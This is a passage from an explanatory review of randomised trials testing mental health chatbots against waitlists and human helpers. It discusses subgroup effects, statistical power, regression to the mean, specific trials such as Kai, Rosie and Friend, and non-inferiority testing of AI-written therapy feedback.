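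Gong and colleagues rated the evidence on depression and anxiety at the end of treatment as low certainty, two steps below the starting point. Their main reasons were the high risk of bias, the large differences between trial results, and imprecision. Indirectness was not one of their main reasons, but someone deciding whether to use a newly released model could reasonably lower the rating another step for it, because none of the 29 trials tested that model.

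## Do results differ by age, gender and health status?

Nobody has yet reliably shown that how much chatbots help depends on age or gender. The severity of people's symptoms at the start seems to matter more, since those who feel fairly well when they join a trial have little room to improve. Most of this evidence comes from comparing trials with one another, which is a poor way to find out who benefits.

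### Comparing people within a trial and between trials

Suppose a trial randomly assigns both students and retired people to a chatbot or a workbook. The researchers can then calculate the chatbot's effect separately for each age group. The chatbot, workbook and questionnaire are the same for both groups, so if the effects differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is probably due to the participants.

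Reviewers who pool published trials usually have only one overall result from each. They might sort the trials by average age and compare the pooled effects, but trials that recruit different people tend to differ in other ways. In the invented example below, chatbot users improve by 5 points on the PHQ-9 whatever their age, and the standard deviation is 5.

| Participants | Control | Fall with chatbot | Fall in control group | Effect size |
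|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Waitlist | 5 points | 2 points | 0.6 |
| Older adults | Workbook | 5 points | 4 points | 0.2 |

In a review of these trials, the chatbot would appear to work three times as well for students, but the whole difference comes from the control groups.

Comparing people within one trial avoids this problem but takes many more participants. Call V the variance (the squared standard error) of the chatbot's effect in the whole trial. Each half of the trial has half the people, so the effect in each half has a variance of 2V. Subtracting one effect from the other adds the variances:

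variance of the difference = 2V + 2V = 4V

Because variance falls in proportion to sample size, a trial needs four times as many people to measure the difference in effect between two groups as precisely as the overall effect. If a chatbot has an effect of 0.6 in women and 0.2 in men, averaging 0.4, a trial of 200 people has about an 80% chance of detecting the average effect but only about a 29% chance of detecting the difference of 0.4. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 800 people, or about 3,200 if the difference were 0.2. The Limbic Care trial, one of the larger ones, had 540.

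Testing each group separately can make similar effects look different. For example, if the effect is 0.45 among 120 women and 0.35 among 60 men, the women's result is statistically significant and the men's is not. This doesn't mean the chatbot works only for women. The two effects barely differ, and the men's estimate is less precise only because there were fewer men.

### Age

*Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (Feng, Hang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 trials with 1,974 people aged 12 to 25. After correction for publication bias, the effect on depression was 0.61 (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.86). The effect was 0.74 among people with subclinical symptoms (too mild for a diagnosis). The effect on anxiety was 0.06 (−0.21 to 0.32), and stress and well-being hardly changed either.

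It is odd that depression improved that much while well-being did not change, though the trials may not all have measured both. The review had no older participants, so it can't show that young people benefit more than older people. Its interval for depression overlaps with those of most reviews of adults.

Shao, Chen and colleagues got a different result for anxiety in their October 2026 review of university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*. They found effects of 0.41 on depression (0.27 to 0.56) and 0.44 on anxiety (0.27 to 0.60).

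The choice of trials probably explains the disagreement better than any characteristic of students. The depression figure comes from only three trials, all of which compared a chatbot with a waitlist. Shao and colleagues left out the Woebot, XiaoE and XiaoNan trials, which had each given a control group something to read, because those papers did not report results in a form they could pool. One of the waitlist trials, with 995 distressed Israeli students across its three groups, probably dominates the average, and it came out long after Feng and colleagues stopped searching in August 2024.

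Shao and colleagues also pooled two British trials that compared MYLO, a scripted program for talking through a problem, with ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s. MYLO did slightly worse, by 0.17 on depression and 0.19 on anxiety. Both confidence intervals run from about −0.9 to 0.6, so either program could be much better than the other. The intervals are wide largely because of the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which uses a multiplier of 12.7 when there are only two trials. The trials date from 2014 and 2018 and provide no evidence on whether a modern generative chatbot would beat a simpler one.

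For adults, the reviews contradict one another about age. Yuan and colleagues found a larger effect on depression in trials with people under 30 than in trials with people aged 30 to 64. Li and colleagues found the reverse in 2023, with larger effects in elderly adults. Du and colleagues found no significant difference by age.

The result from Yuan and colleagues has the same weakness as the invented example. Their ten trials split evenly by participants' average age, with five in each group. Four of the five trials with younger participants gave the control group a book, compared with one of the five with older participants. The trials with older participants also recruited different kinds of people, including new mothers, people with irritable bowel syndrome and people with panic symptoms. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and Yuan and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory.

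There is much less evidence on children and older people. *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health* covers 20 studies of generative chatbots that offered support or therapy. One involved children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and one involved older adults. Du and colleagues left under-14s out of their review, citing ethical restrictions and the need for a guardian's consent. Tieu and colleagues summarise a review of 18 trials in which the reported ages ranged from about 19 to 40. The oldest sample in Yuan and colleagues' review was 23 Italian workers with an average age of 56, eight of whom used the chatbot. Effects found in students may not carry over to children or older people, and these reviews have too little data to test whether they do.

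### Gender

Gong and colleagues found that the effect on anxiety varied with the percentage of women in a trial. This is again a comparison between trials, so it can't show that women and men respond differently. If trials with new mothers happened to use weak controls, for example, chatbots would look better in mostly female samples even if they helped both sexes equally.

Women are well represented in this research. They made up about two-thirds of the students in the first Woebot trial, and some studies of birth or infertility recruited only women. An uneven sample makes a gender difference even harder to detect. The number of people needed is multiplied by 1 ÷ (p × (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of women. This multiplier is 4 for an even split and 6.25 if 80% of the sample are women, so the 200-person trial would need 800 people in the first case and 1,250 in the second.

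Researchers could test whether chatbots work better for women or men without running a very large trial, by combining individual participants' records from several trials and comparing women with men within each one. Until someone does this, claims that chatbots suit either gender better are guesses.

### Mild symptoms, diagnosed disorders and physical illness

Li and colleagues found larger effects in clinical and subclinical groups than in healthy ones. The Therabot trial found large effects in all three of its diagnostic groups, while Sohn and colleagues found almost no effect on depression in non-clinical groups. That last result may reflect a floor effect, in which a treatment that works appears ineffective because healthy people have few symptoms to lose. For example, the lowest possible score on the PHQ-9 is 0, so a treatment that removes a third of a person's symptoms lowers a score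 of 15 to 10, but a score of 3 only to 2.

But reviewers classify the same participants differently. Yuan and colleagues describe the women in the postpartum Woebot trial as clinically diagnosed and the participants in the Malawi trial as subclinical. Gong and colleagues cite both trials as examples of studies that included people without symptoms. Yuan and colleagues also label the first Woebot trial subclinical, despite its students' high scores. A difference between "clinical" and "subclinical" trials could therefore easily appear or disappear depending on which team sorts them.

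People selected for high scores also tend to score lower the next time, even without treatment. A questionnaire about the past two weeks catches some people in an unusually bad fortnight, and most of them will have a more ordinary one later. This is regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between two scores taken some weeks apart and the overall average stays the same:

expected later score = population average + r × (first score − population average)

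If the population averages 6 on a symptom scale and the correlation between repeated scores is 0.7, people who average 14 when they join a trial would be expected to average 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 11.6 later, a fall of 2.4 points, even without treatment. Randomisation keeps this fall from biasing the between-group effect size, but it still contributes to the change within each group. The fall is larger in samples chosen for their high scores, so a chatbot with no effect will seem to help depressed people more than healthy ones when judged by within-group change.

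In the Therabot trial, depression scores fell even among people on the waitlist, who had no chatbot. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that their scores dropped by 4.2 points in eight weeks, more than half the 7.9-point drop among Therabot's users. Natural recovery and regression to the mean will both have contributed to the waitlist group's drop.

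There is little evidence on physical illness. In another comparison between trials, Gong and colleagues found that chatbots reduced anxiety more in people with "comorbid" symptoms. Someone with depression and either insomnia or chronic pain might count, because the definition covers any additional physical or psychological symptom, so the finding doesn't isolate physical illness.

*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program* (Lee, Park and Nam, 2026) tested a generative chatbot with 37 women at an infertility clinic in South Korea. The first 19 women received only their usual clinic care. The next 18 also had six sessions over two weeks with the chatbot, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The chatbot group did better on stress (effect size 1.25) and anxiety (0.69). The comparison group did better on depression (0.63), though this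 difference could be due to chance.

Because the researchers did not assign women at random, differences between the groups could explain any of these results. Lee and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may have lowered depression in the comparison group, which started with higher scores. But the gap was only 1 point (8.7 compared with 7.7 on the PHQ-9), and with a correlation of 0.7 between repeated scores, regression would close it by 0.3 points. Previous treatment may matter more, since six of the 19 comparison women had already had a failed cycle of assisted reproduction, compared with one of the 18 chatbot users. Adjusting for this and for starting scores shrank the comparison group's advantage from 1.9 points to 0.8.

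The anxiety questionnaire measured how people felt at that moment, and the chatbot users filled it in immediately after a session. The program offered breathing exercises and a ten-minute meditation, so some of the women may have been only temporarily calm. Over a third of the difference in anxiety between the groups came from the comparison group becoming more anxious. The study is more useful as a test of whether women in fertility treatment will complete such a program. Two withdrew before the end, and the other 18 said they had finished every session.

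### The Rosie trials

A much larger trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, followed 400 pregnant women and new parents for a year and found no effect on anxiety or depression. Headlines about it can mislead because the chatbot, Rosie, does not provide therapy. The University of Maryland's *Pocket-Sized Support for New Parents* describes Rosie as a service that answers health questions on topics such as medicine doses, breastfeeding and babies' sleep. Its developers hoped that reliable answers would help parents worry less.

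Participants had to speak English, be at least 14, belong to a racial or ethnic minority, and be pregnant or caring for a baby under six months old. Gallagher lists no minimum symptom score among the entry criteria. Participants came from 49 US states and Washington, DC. About 47% were Black, 20% Asian and 16% Hispanic. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that their average age was 33 and that half already had their baby.

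Researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to the Rosie chatbot and half to a book club that sent a children's book every month. Rosie users earned 50 cents for each question they asked, up to $45, and nearly all asked at least one. The book group could also contact the study's staff, which might have helped them a little and narrowed any difference between the groups.

After 12 months, the Rosie group scored 0.23 points lower than the book group on the PHQ-9 (confidence interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher) and 0.10 points higher on the GAD-7 (from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). An average benefit of much more than 1 point on either questionnaire is therefore unlikely. But half the participants started with a score of 3 or less on the PHQ-9 and 2 or less on the GAD-7, so a large drop was impossible for most of them.

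The trial is much less informative about people who became unwell. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the Rosie group (interval 0.70 to 2.36), so Rosie could have prevented nearly a third of these cases or more than doubled them. For anxiety, the ratio was 1.06 (0.61 to 1.83).

Rosie also made no clear difference to emergency visits, postpartum check-ups, contraception or sleep. Among participants who were pregnant when they joined, the Rosie group reported 1.4 times as many pregnancy complications (1.02 to 1.92). The difference did not appear in analyses of the whole year's data, and the researchers suggest that Rosie's users may just have noticed or reported more symptoms. The difference could also be due to chance, given how many outcomes they measured.

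Heavier users of the Rosie chatbot had anxiety scores 1.6 points higher than lighter users, but also slept half an hour longer. People chose how much to use Rosie, so neither finding shows that the chatbot caused the difference. Anxious parents, for example, may have used it more because they had more questions about their child's health.

Gallagher contrasts these results with Therabot's and points out that the trials differed in participants, control condition and length. The chatbots also had different purposes. Therabot was designed to treat people with significant symptoms, while Rosie gave health information to users who mostly felt well. The Rosie trial is good evidence that an information chatbot doesn't lift the average mood of new parents who are already doing fairly well, but weak evidence about whether a therapy chatbot would help a mother with postpartum depression.

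A pilot of the Spanish version had similar limits. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 30 women to Rosie or the book club for three months. Their average starting scores were below 4 on both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7.

Anxiety fell by 2.0 points in the Rosie group, a significant change, and by 1.5 points in the book group, which was not significant. But the difference between the groups was about half a point, which was not significant either (P = 0.65). Depression also did not differ significantly between the groups, and one Rosie user whose score rose from 4 to 12 halved her group's average improvement. Norell and colleagues say the pilot was too small to test whether Rosie works. The women liked Rosie, and they asked it fewer questions as the weeks went by.

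### Who is missing from the trials

The people with the most serious problems are often absent. Du and colleagues excluded studies of several groups from their review:

- people at risk of suicide
- people with psychotic disorders or bipolar disorder
- people with severe cognitive impairment, dementia or brain injury

Individual trials have similar rules. Limbic excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Lee and colleagues excluded women who were taking antidepressants or had recently had counselling or psychiatric treatment for infertility-related stress. Severely depressed people are the most likely to be receiving care, so rules about treatment exclude many of them even when a trial sets no upper limit on symptom scores.

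Researchers have good reason to be careful with an untested program, but the exclusions limit what the results can show. A trial that screened out suicidal people and reported no safety incidents does not show that its chatbot is safe for them. In ordinary use there may be no screening, and people whom most of these trials would have rejected can use a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

The trials also come from a small set of countries. Of the 18 in the review that Tieu and colleagues summarise, eight took place in the United States, three in China, two in South Korea, and one each in Canada, Switzerland, Poland, Italy and Japan. The ten trials in Yuan and colleagues' review add Malawi, and the main student trials that Shao and colleagues list add Britain, Argentina and Israel. None of these trials took place in South Asia or an Arab country, and Malawi is the only African country represented.

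The Malawi trial had one of the smallest effects on depression. Its program and participants differed from those in the other trials, as did the country, so the result doesn't show that chatbots work less well in poorer countries.

Language also limits the evidence. Gong, Yuan and Du and their colleagues all accepted only studies published in English or Chinese, so their averages exclude trials published only in other languages, such as Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Translation can also change how a chatbot performs. About half of the Spanish Rosie's sources were machine-translated English pages, and native speakers judged 97 of a sample of 100 to be acceptable or better. That check did not cover Rosie's answers.

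## Who improves more when people are randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human helper?

Few trials have randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a human helper, and their results conflict. Women in Ukrainian war zones improved more with therapists than with a chatbot. Among Israeli students, anxiety fell with a chatbot but rose in group therapy. Three other trials found no clear difference. Shao and colleagues list 23 studies of chatbots for students, but they describe comparisons only with waitlists, information and other software.

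The human helpers ranged from licensed psychologists to undergraduates with three months' training, and only some of them met people in person. The amount of help also varied. If one group gets three hours a week with a therapist and the other can use a chatbot whenever they like, a difference in results could come from the type of helper or the amount of help.

### Therapists three times a week

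Spytska (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, studied 104 women with diagnosed anxiety disorders who were living in active war zones. One group used a chatbot called Friend for daily support. The other had three 60-minute in-person therapy sessions a week. Anxiety fell in both groups, but it fell more in the therapy group.

| Fall in anxiety | Friend | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
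| Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale | 30% | 45% |
| Beck Anxiety Inventory | 35% | 50% |

An interviewer scores the Hamilton scale, while patients fill in the Beck questionnaire themselves. The two measures agree, which counts in the trial's favour because most chatbot trials rely on self-report alone.

These percentages, like those Dartmouth announced for Therabot, describe change within each group and can't be converted directly to an effect size. If both groups started at 24 on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 56, they would end at about 17 and 13, a gap of 3.6 points. That would be an effect size of 0.6 in the therapists' favour if the standard deviation were 6, or 0.4 if it were 9.

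Three sessions a week is also a lot of therapy. Most people choosing between a chatbot and a therapist would get one. Spytska credits the therapists' advantage to their emotional depth and adaptability, but the trial can't rule out that some of it came from getting three hours of anyone's attention each week.

The trial also can't show that Friend worked, because every woman got one treatment or the other and there was no untreated group for comparison. People often improve without treatment, as Therabot's waitlist group did. Anxiety in a war zone presumably also rises and falls with the fighting, which would affect both groups.

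It is also unclear whether Friend uses AI. Spytska describes it as AI-powered, but two months later Frankova and Sijbrandij (2025) described a Ukrainian chatbot of the same name that contains no AI, in *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations*. That chatbot runs on the messaging app Telegram and follows a decision tree based on psychological first aid, a set of principles for calming and supporting people straight after a crisis. It went live on the second day of Russia's full-scale invasion, and more than 100,000 people have used it.

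The Friend that Frankova and Sijbrandij describe is a single exercise of up to 30 minutes, meant for the first hours to months after a traumatic event, so it would be a strange choice for treating an anxiety disorder daily. They cite several evaluations of their Friend but not Spytska's trial, though it may have been published too late for them to include. This suggests but doesn't prove that Spytska tested a different program. If it was the same one, the trial compared therapists with a scripted chatbot.

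### Students posing as a chatbot

In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) recruited 90 young adults in China, nearly all students, with at least mild anxiety on the GAD-7. Thirty had CBT-style text conversations with a generative chatbot running on GPT-3.5, thirty had them with human counsellors, and thirty got nothing. Both treated groups got the same amount of help, with two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks.

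The counsellors were undergraduates in psychology and psychiatry. Thirty had trained for three months, practising on an AI "client" and on actors, and the researchers picked the ten who met their standard. An experienced psychotherapist supervised them throughout. The people they counselled believed they were talking to an AI, and learned the truth only after the study ended.

In nearly every other comparison of this kind, people know whether a therapist or a chatbot is helping them, and that knowledge could change how they feel, how much they disclose and how they fill in a questionnaire. Because of the deception, everyone who got help in this study held the same belief about whether a person was listening, so a difference between the two groups should come from the replies themselves.

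To keep up the pretence, the students had to learn to write like an AI. In interviews afterwards, participants mentioned mechanical language 21 times when discussing the students and 15 times when discussing the chatbot. They mentioned slow replies 53 times, always about the students. Huang and colleagues think the disguise suppressed the warmth and flexibility that make human therapy work, and that the real gap between humans and chatbots is therefore wider than the trial found.

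That is plausible, but the disguise may have helped the students too. Some of the people they counselled said that talking to an AI eased their worries about privacy and stigma, and they might have been less open with someone they knew was a fellow student. Matching the hours also removed the chatbot's main practical advantage, its availability at any time, because researchers switched it on only for scheduled sessions.

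These are the average GAD-7 scores, with everyone analysed as assigned:

| | Start | After four weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.97 | 6.04 | 1.93 |
| Student counsellors | 9.17 | 5.60 | 3.57 |
| No treatment | 8.77 | 7.97 | 0.80 |

Neither the chatbot nor the students did significantly better than no treatment. Both groups finished about 2 points below the untreated group, but with 30 people in each, the differences could be due to chance (P = 0.23 for the chatbot and 0.09 for the students).

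Scores fell almost twice as much in the students' group as in the chatbot group, but the two groups finished less than half a point apart because the students' group had started 1.2 points higher. The higher start gave that group more room to improve, but adjusting for this, with a correlation of 0.7 between repeated scores, only reduces the students' advantage from 1.6 points to about 1.3. A gap of that size could also be due to chance in a trial this small.

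When Huang and colleagues excluded the three people who dropped out, the students did beat no treatment, and the P value fell from 0.09 to 0.009. The percentages in their table of starting scores add up only if the students' group had 27 members instead of 30. All three dropouts must therefore have come from that group, and by the same arithmetic all three had started with moderate or severe anxiety. The main analysis assumed that they hadn't improved. It is more trustworthy, because removing three of the more anxious people from one group makes that group's results look better.

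The groups differed most clearly in how much people felt they had gained. On a scale from 15 to 75, people helped by student counsellors rated the benefit at 63.7 on average, compared with 54.0 for chatbot users, an effect size of about 0.95. A general preference for humans can't explain this, since both groups thought they had been talking to a machine. Participants mentioned the chatbot's formulaic style 34 times but never made that complaint about the students. The chatbot group stopped improving after the second week, while the student counsellors' group improved faster in the second half.

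Huang and colleagues call the study exploratory. They selected these 90 people from a larger registered project and admit that this could have biased the results. Their dates are also inconsistent. They say they settled the selection rules in April 2024, after the larger project had finished collecting its first data, but the trial ran from August to October that year. GPT-3.5 was already old by then. A current model might well be less formulaic, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

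### A nurse hotline

In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 124 parents in Hong Kong to one of these two services between October 2022 and March 2023. The chatbot used a large language model and drew on information about COVID-19 vaccines, government rules and health services. Neither service offered a course of therapy. Parents filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 straight after contacting their assigned service.

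That timing is a poor fit for the questionnaires, which ask about the past two weeks. A reassuring conversation can't change how often someone felt hopeless during those weeks, though it may change how they remember them. The parents also had little distress to relieve, with average starting scores of about 5 on both questionnaires.

Depression scores fell by 1.5 points with the chatbot and 0.7 with the nurse hotline, and anxiety scores fell by 1.3 and 0.3. Neither difference between the groups was significant. Chen and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was comparable to the hotline, but showing that would have required a non-inferiority test.

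After adjustment for starting scores, chatbot users finished 0.9 points lower (better) on the PHQ-9 depression scale than people helped by nurses, with a confidence interval from about 0.4 points worse to 2.2 points better. Taken at face value, that nearly rules out the nurses being better by even half a point.

All 62 people in the chatbot group returned both questionnaires, but only 41 of the 62 in the nurse group did. The analysis leaves out the other 21, a third of the nurse group. The table shows how the comparison of depression scores changes with different guesses about their results.

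| If the missing 21 people's PHQ-9 scores | Nurse group's average fall | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|
| fell by 0.7 points, like the other 41 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| didn't change | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| fell by 2.9 points | 1.5 | 0 |
| fell by 4 points | 1.8 | −0.4 |

Nobody knows whether people in the nurse group didn't fill in another form because they felt better after the call or because they found it useless and gave up on the study. Oddly, Chen and colleagues also report that the nurse group answered follow-up questionnaires faster and that chatbot users usually needed more than one reminder. If so, some of the chatbot group's "immediate" scores were collected later than the nurse group's, which makes the two sets harder to compare.

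Chen and colleagues cite another trial, which compared ChatGPT-3.5 with education by nurses for people nervous about an operation and also found no difference. Like their own trial, it is better evidence about giving information than about therapy.

### Therapist-led groups

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and most widely reported trial with a human-delivered arm, which also appears in Shao and colleagues' review. The researchers assigned 995 Israeli students who reported psychological distress, mostly mild to moderate, to a chatbot called Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waitlist (328).

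Kai is a partly generative chatbot that runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines structured exercises from CBT and other therapies with open conversation, and it keeps track of what users have said. It isn't wholly automated, because clinicians review messages that the software flags as risky. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* also mentions a human support team on call around the clock.

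After 12 weeks, Kai users' anxiety had improved by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 than the therapy groups' (confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67) and 2.15 points more than the waitlist's, an effect size of about 0.45 in both comparisons. HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, among students who started above the clinical cut-off for anxiety, 58% of Kai users finished below it, compared with 14% in group therapy and 10% on the waitlist.

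A second paper on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), gives the average scores behind these differences. It covers 977 students instead of 995, without explaining why, but it has the same registration number, so it shouldn't be counted as a separate trial.

| | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anxiety (GAD-7)** | | | |
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
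| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |
| **Depression (PHQ-9)** | | | |
| Kai | 7.64 | 6.72 | 6.52 |
| Group therapy | 8.15 | 7.88 | 8.04 |
| Waitlist | 7.91 | 8.90 | 8.75 |

Kai users improved by only 0.9 points on anxiety, and more than half of their lead over the other two groups came from those groups getting worse. Students in group therapy ended up with the same level of anxiety as those on the waitlist, so the therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. Kai's lead over group therapy is therefore much less impressive than a lead over an effective treatment would be.

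The groups did help with depression, finishing 1.25 points better than the waitlist. Kai users did 0.65 points better than the groups, but that difference was not significant after Shoshani and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell about equally in all three arms of the trial.

The therapy may have done little for anxiety partly because the groups were large. Each had about 20 members, so a 90-minute session allowed an average of about four and a half minutes of talking per person, even if the psychologist never spoke. Low attendance doesn't explain the result, since students came to an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions. The country was also under prolonged strain. Shoshani told The Jerusalem Post that many of the students had served long stretches of reserve duty and that some were still serving during the study. A chatbot on the phone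 may suit people under that kind of stress better than a weekly appointment across town, and the groups might have done better in calmer conditions.

The two treatments seem to have taken about the same time. Group members attended 10.3 sessions on average, or 77 minutes a week, and Shoshani and colleagues give a rough figure of 82 minutes for Kai users. They evidently estimated it from the word count, since it equals exactly one minute for every 20 words. If the 221 messages they report per user are the total for the 12 weeks, the average message was nearly 90 words. That is long for WhatsApp, so the word count may include Kai's replies.

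Lonelier students gained more from Kai. Its effect on anxiety was 2.9 points among the loneliest and 1.1 among the least lonely. This comparison is within one large trial, so it is better evidence than most on who benefits. The loneliest also wrote about twice as much to Kai, and Shoshani and colleagues suggest that this is why they improved more. But students chose how much to write, and those who felt Kai was helping may have kept writing for that reason.

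Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot (HCPLive; Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). To reduce bias, an assistant with no ties to the company handled the randomisation, and the analysts didn't know which group was which. But the team also designed the group therapy that Kai was tested against, and they could have chosen a stronger comparison than a group of 20.

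They also registered the trial late. Its entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), dates from 12 May 2025, about a month after data collection began. The entry lists six main outcomes, including substance use, but the published trial has only the other five as main outcomes.

The second paper also lists the same number of students at the start and after 12 weeks in all three groups. Either every student returned the second questionnaire, or the researchers filled in missing scores or left out students without them. A full response would be surprising, given that 36% were missing three months later.

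The result could still be right despite these limitations, and an effect of 0.45 in a trial this size is very unlikely to be chance. But an independent team should repeat the trial with smaller groups before anyone concludes that Kai treats anxiety better than group therapy. Shoshani told HCPLive that she would not describe the finding as AI being better than therapy.

An older trial compared Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group over four weeks. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a 2025 review, describes Woebot as non-inferior for depression, but it gives no effect size and notes that the trial reported no significance testing. Without a test against a margin, "non-inferior" means only that the two groups' averages looked similar.

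### The trials side by side

| Trial | Chatbot | Human helper | In person? | Time | People (chatbot / human) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spytska | Friend, type uncertain | Therapists | Yes | Daily use against 3 hours a week | 104 in total | Therapists better for anxiety |
| Huang and colleagues | Generative (GPT-3.5) | Supervised undergraduates posing as AI | No, by text | Equal, 2 hours a week | 30 / 30 | No clear difference in anxiety |
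| Chen and colleagues | Partly generative, for health information | Nurses | No, by hotline | One contact each | 62 / 62, of whom 62 / 41 finished | No significant difference |
| Shoshani and colleagues | Kai, partly generative | Psychologists leading groups of about 20 | Yes | Roughly equal, about 80 minutes a week | 336 / 331 | Kai better for anxiety, no significant difference for depression |
| Woebot trial in the 2025 youth review | Scripted | Clinician leading a CBT group | – | Four weeks | – | Similar for depression, no test reported |

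The Kai trial is the only one that compares a recent, at least partly generative chatbot with qualified therapists in person and has enough people to detect a modest difference. Its therapists saw students in groups of 20, so there are no such trials of individual therapy. If a chatbot and a therapist are equally effective, a trial would need about 393 people in each group to show that the chatbot is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse.

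Shoshani's team has planned a second experiment that comes closest to this comparison. Students get Kai, a place on a waitlist, or weekly individual sessions with the university's counselling service for three months. The ISRCTN registry lists no results from it.

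## Can AI take over part of a therapist's work without worse outcomes?

Nobody has yet shown in a randomised trial that AI can take over part of a therapist's work without worse outcomes. The closest attempt, in Sweden, found a small difference in favour of human therapists but ended with too few participants to settle the question.

Most research on generative chatbots already combines the chatbot with some human support. In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, 18 studies did this, with support from a clinician or a teacher, for example, and only eight used the chatbot alone.

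Written feedback is probably one of the easier tasks to hand over to AI. In guided internet CBT, patients work through an online course, and a therapist writes to them about their exercises, usually once a week. This takes about 20 minutes per patient per week, according to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) describes the time spent reading and replying as a limit on how many people such courses can reach. Therapists who only had to check an AI's drafts could take on more patients, but that is only worth doing if patients don't end up much worse off.

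### What a non-inferiority test shows

Because finding no difference doesn't show that two treatments are equally good, researchers use a non-inferiority test. They start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse and look for evidence against this. First they choose the margin, the largest shortfall they are willing to accept. On a questionnaire where lower scores are better:

shortfall = AI group's final average − human group's final average

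non-inferior if the upper end of the shortfall's 95% confidence interval is below the margin

A positive shortfall means the AI group did worse. In these invented trials, the margin is 2 points on the PHQ-9.

| Invented trial | Shortfall (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 (−3.0 to 4.0) | No | No |
| Large | 0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | No | Yes |
| Very large | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | Yes, AI worse | Yes |

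The first two trials have the same average result, and neither difference is significant, but only the large trial rules out the AI being 2 points worse. In the very large trial, the AI is almost certainly a little worse but still passes the test, because the researchers decided beforehand that a gap of that size was acceptable.

A non-inferiority test is too easy to pass if its margin is too wide. Suppose adding a therapist's feedback to the course lowers symptom scores by a further 1.5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the course without any feedback could be judged non-inferior to the course with a therapist's feedback.

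Researchers also need evidence that the human component worked in their own trial, a requirement known as assay sensitivity. If patients never opened their messages, AI and human feedback would produce the same results, even if the AI's messages were bad. The most direct check is to include a group that gets everything except the feedback.

### AI-written feedback for social anxiety

Hlynsson and colleagues included such a group. They randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety disorder to six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course, in which people learn about social anxiety and gradually face the situations they fear.

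| Who wrote the weekly feedback | What participants were told | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 44 |
| AI | Human | 44 |
| Human | Human | 45 |
| Human | AI | 43 |
| Nobody (self-help) | – | 44 |
| Nobody (waitlist, no course yet) | – | 43 |

OpenAI models wrote the AI feedback, with GPT-5.1 used after the first weeks. Thirteen therapists wrote the human feedback, ten of them psychology students in their final term of clinical training. The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, on which participants averaged 40.5 at the start. The margin was 0.30 standard deviations, or 3.32 points.

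People with AI feedback finished 1.15 points worse than people with human feedback, with an interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The difference isn't significant, but the interval extends well past 3.32, so the trial did not establish non-inferiority. (The abstract prints this interval beside an effect size of 0.10, but the interval is in questionnaire points.)

AI feedback had little chance of passing the test because the interval extends about 4.8 points on either side of the estimate, which is more than the margin. It would have failed even if both groups had finished with the same average. To pass, the AI group would have had to finish about 1.4 points ahead.

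The interval is wide because the trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants, and only 96 of the 176 people who got feedback supplied a final score, 48 for each source. If the treatments are equally effective, the earlier sample-size formula applies, with the margin in place of the effect size. A trial then needs about 233 people per group with final scores to have a 90% chance of passing with a margin of 0.30. At the Swedish trial's rate of missing data, researchers would have to recruit nearly 430 per group, although weekly scores from people who drop out can make up for some of the missing final scores.

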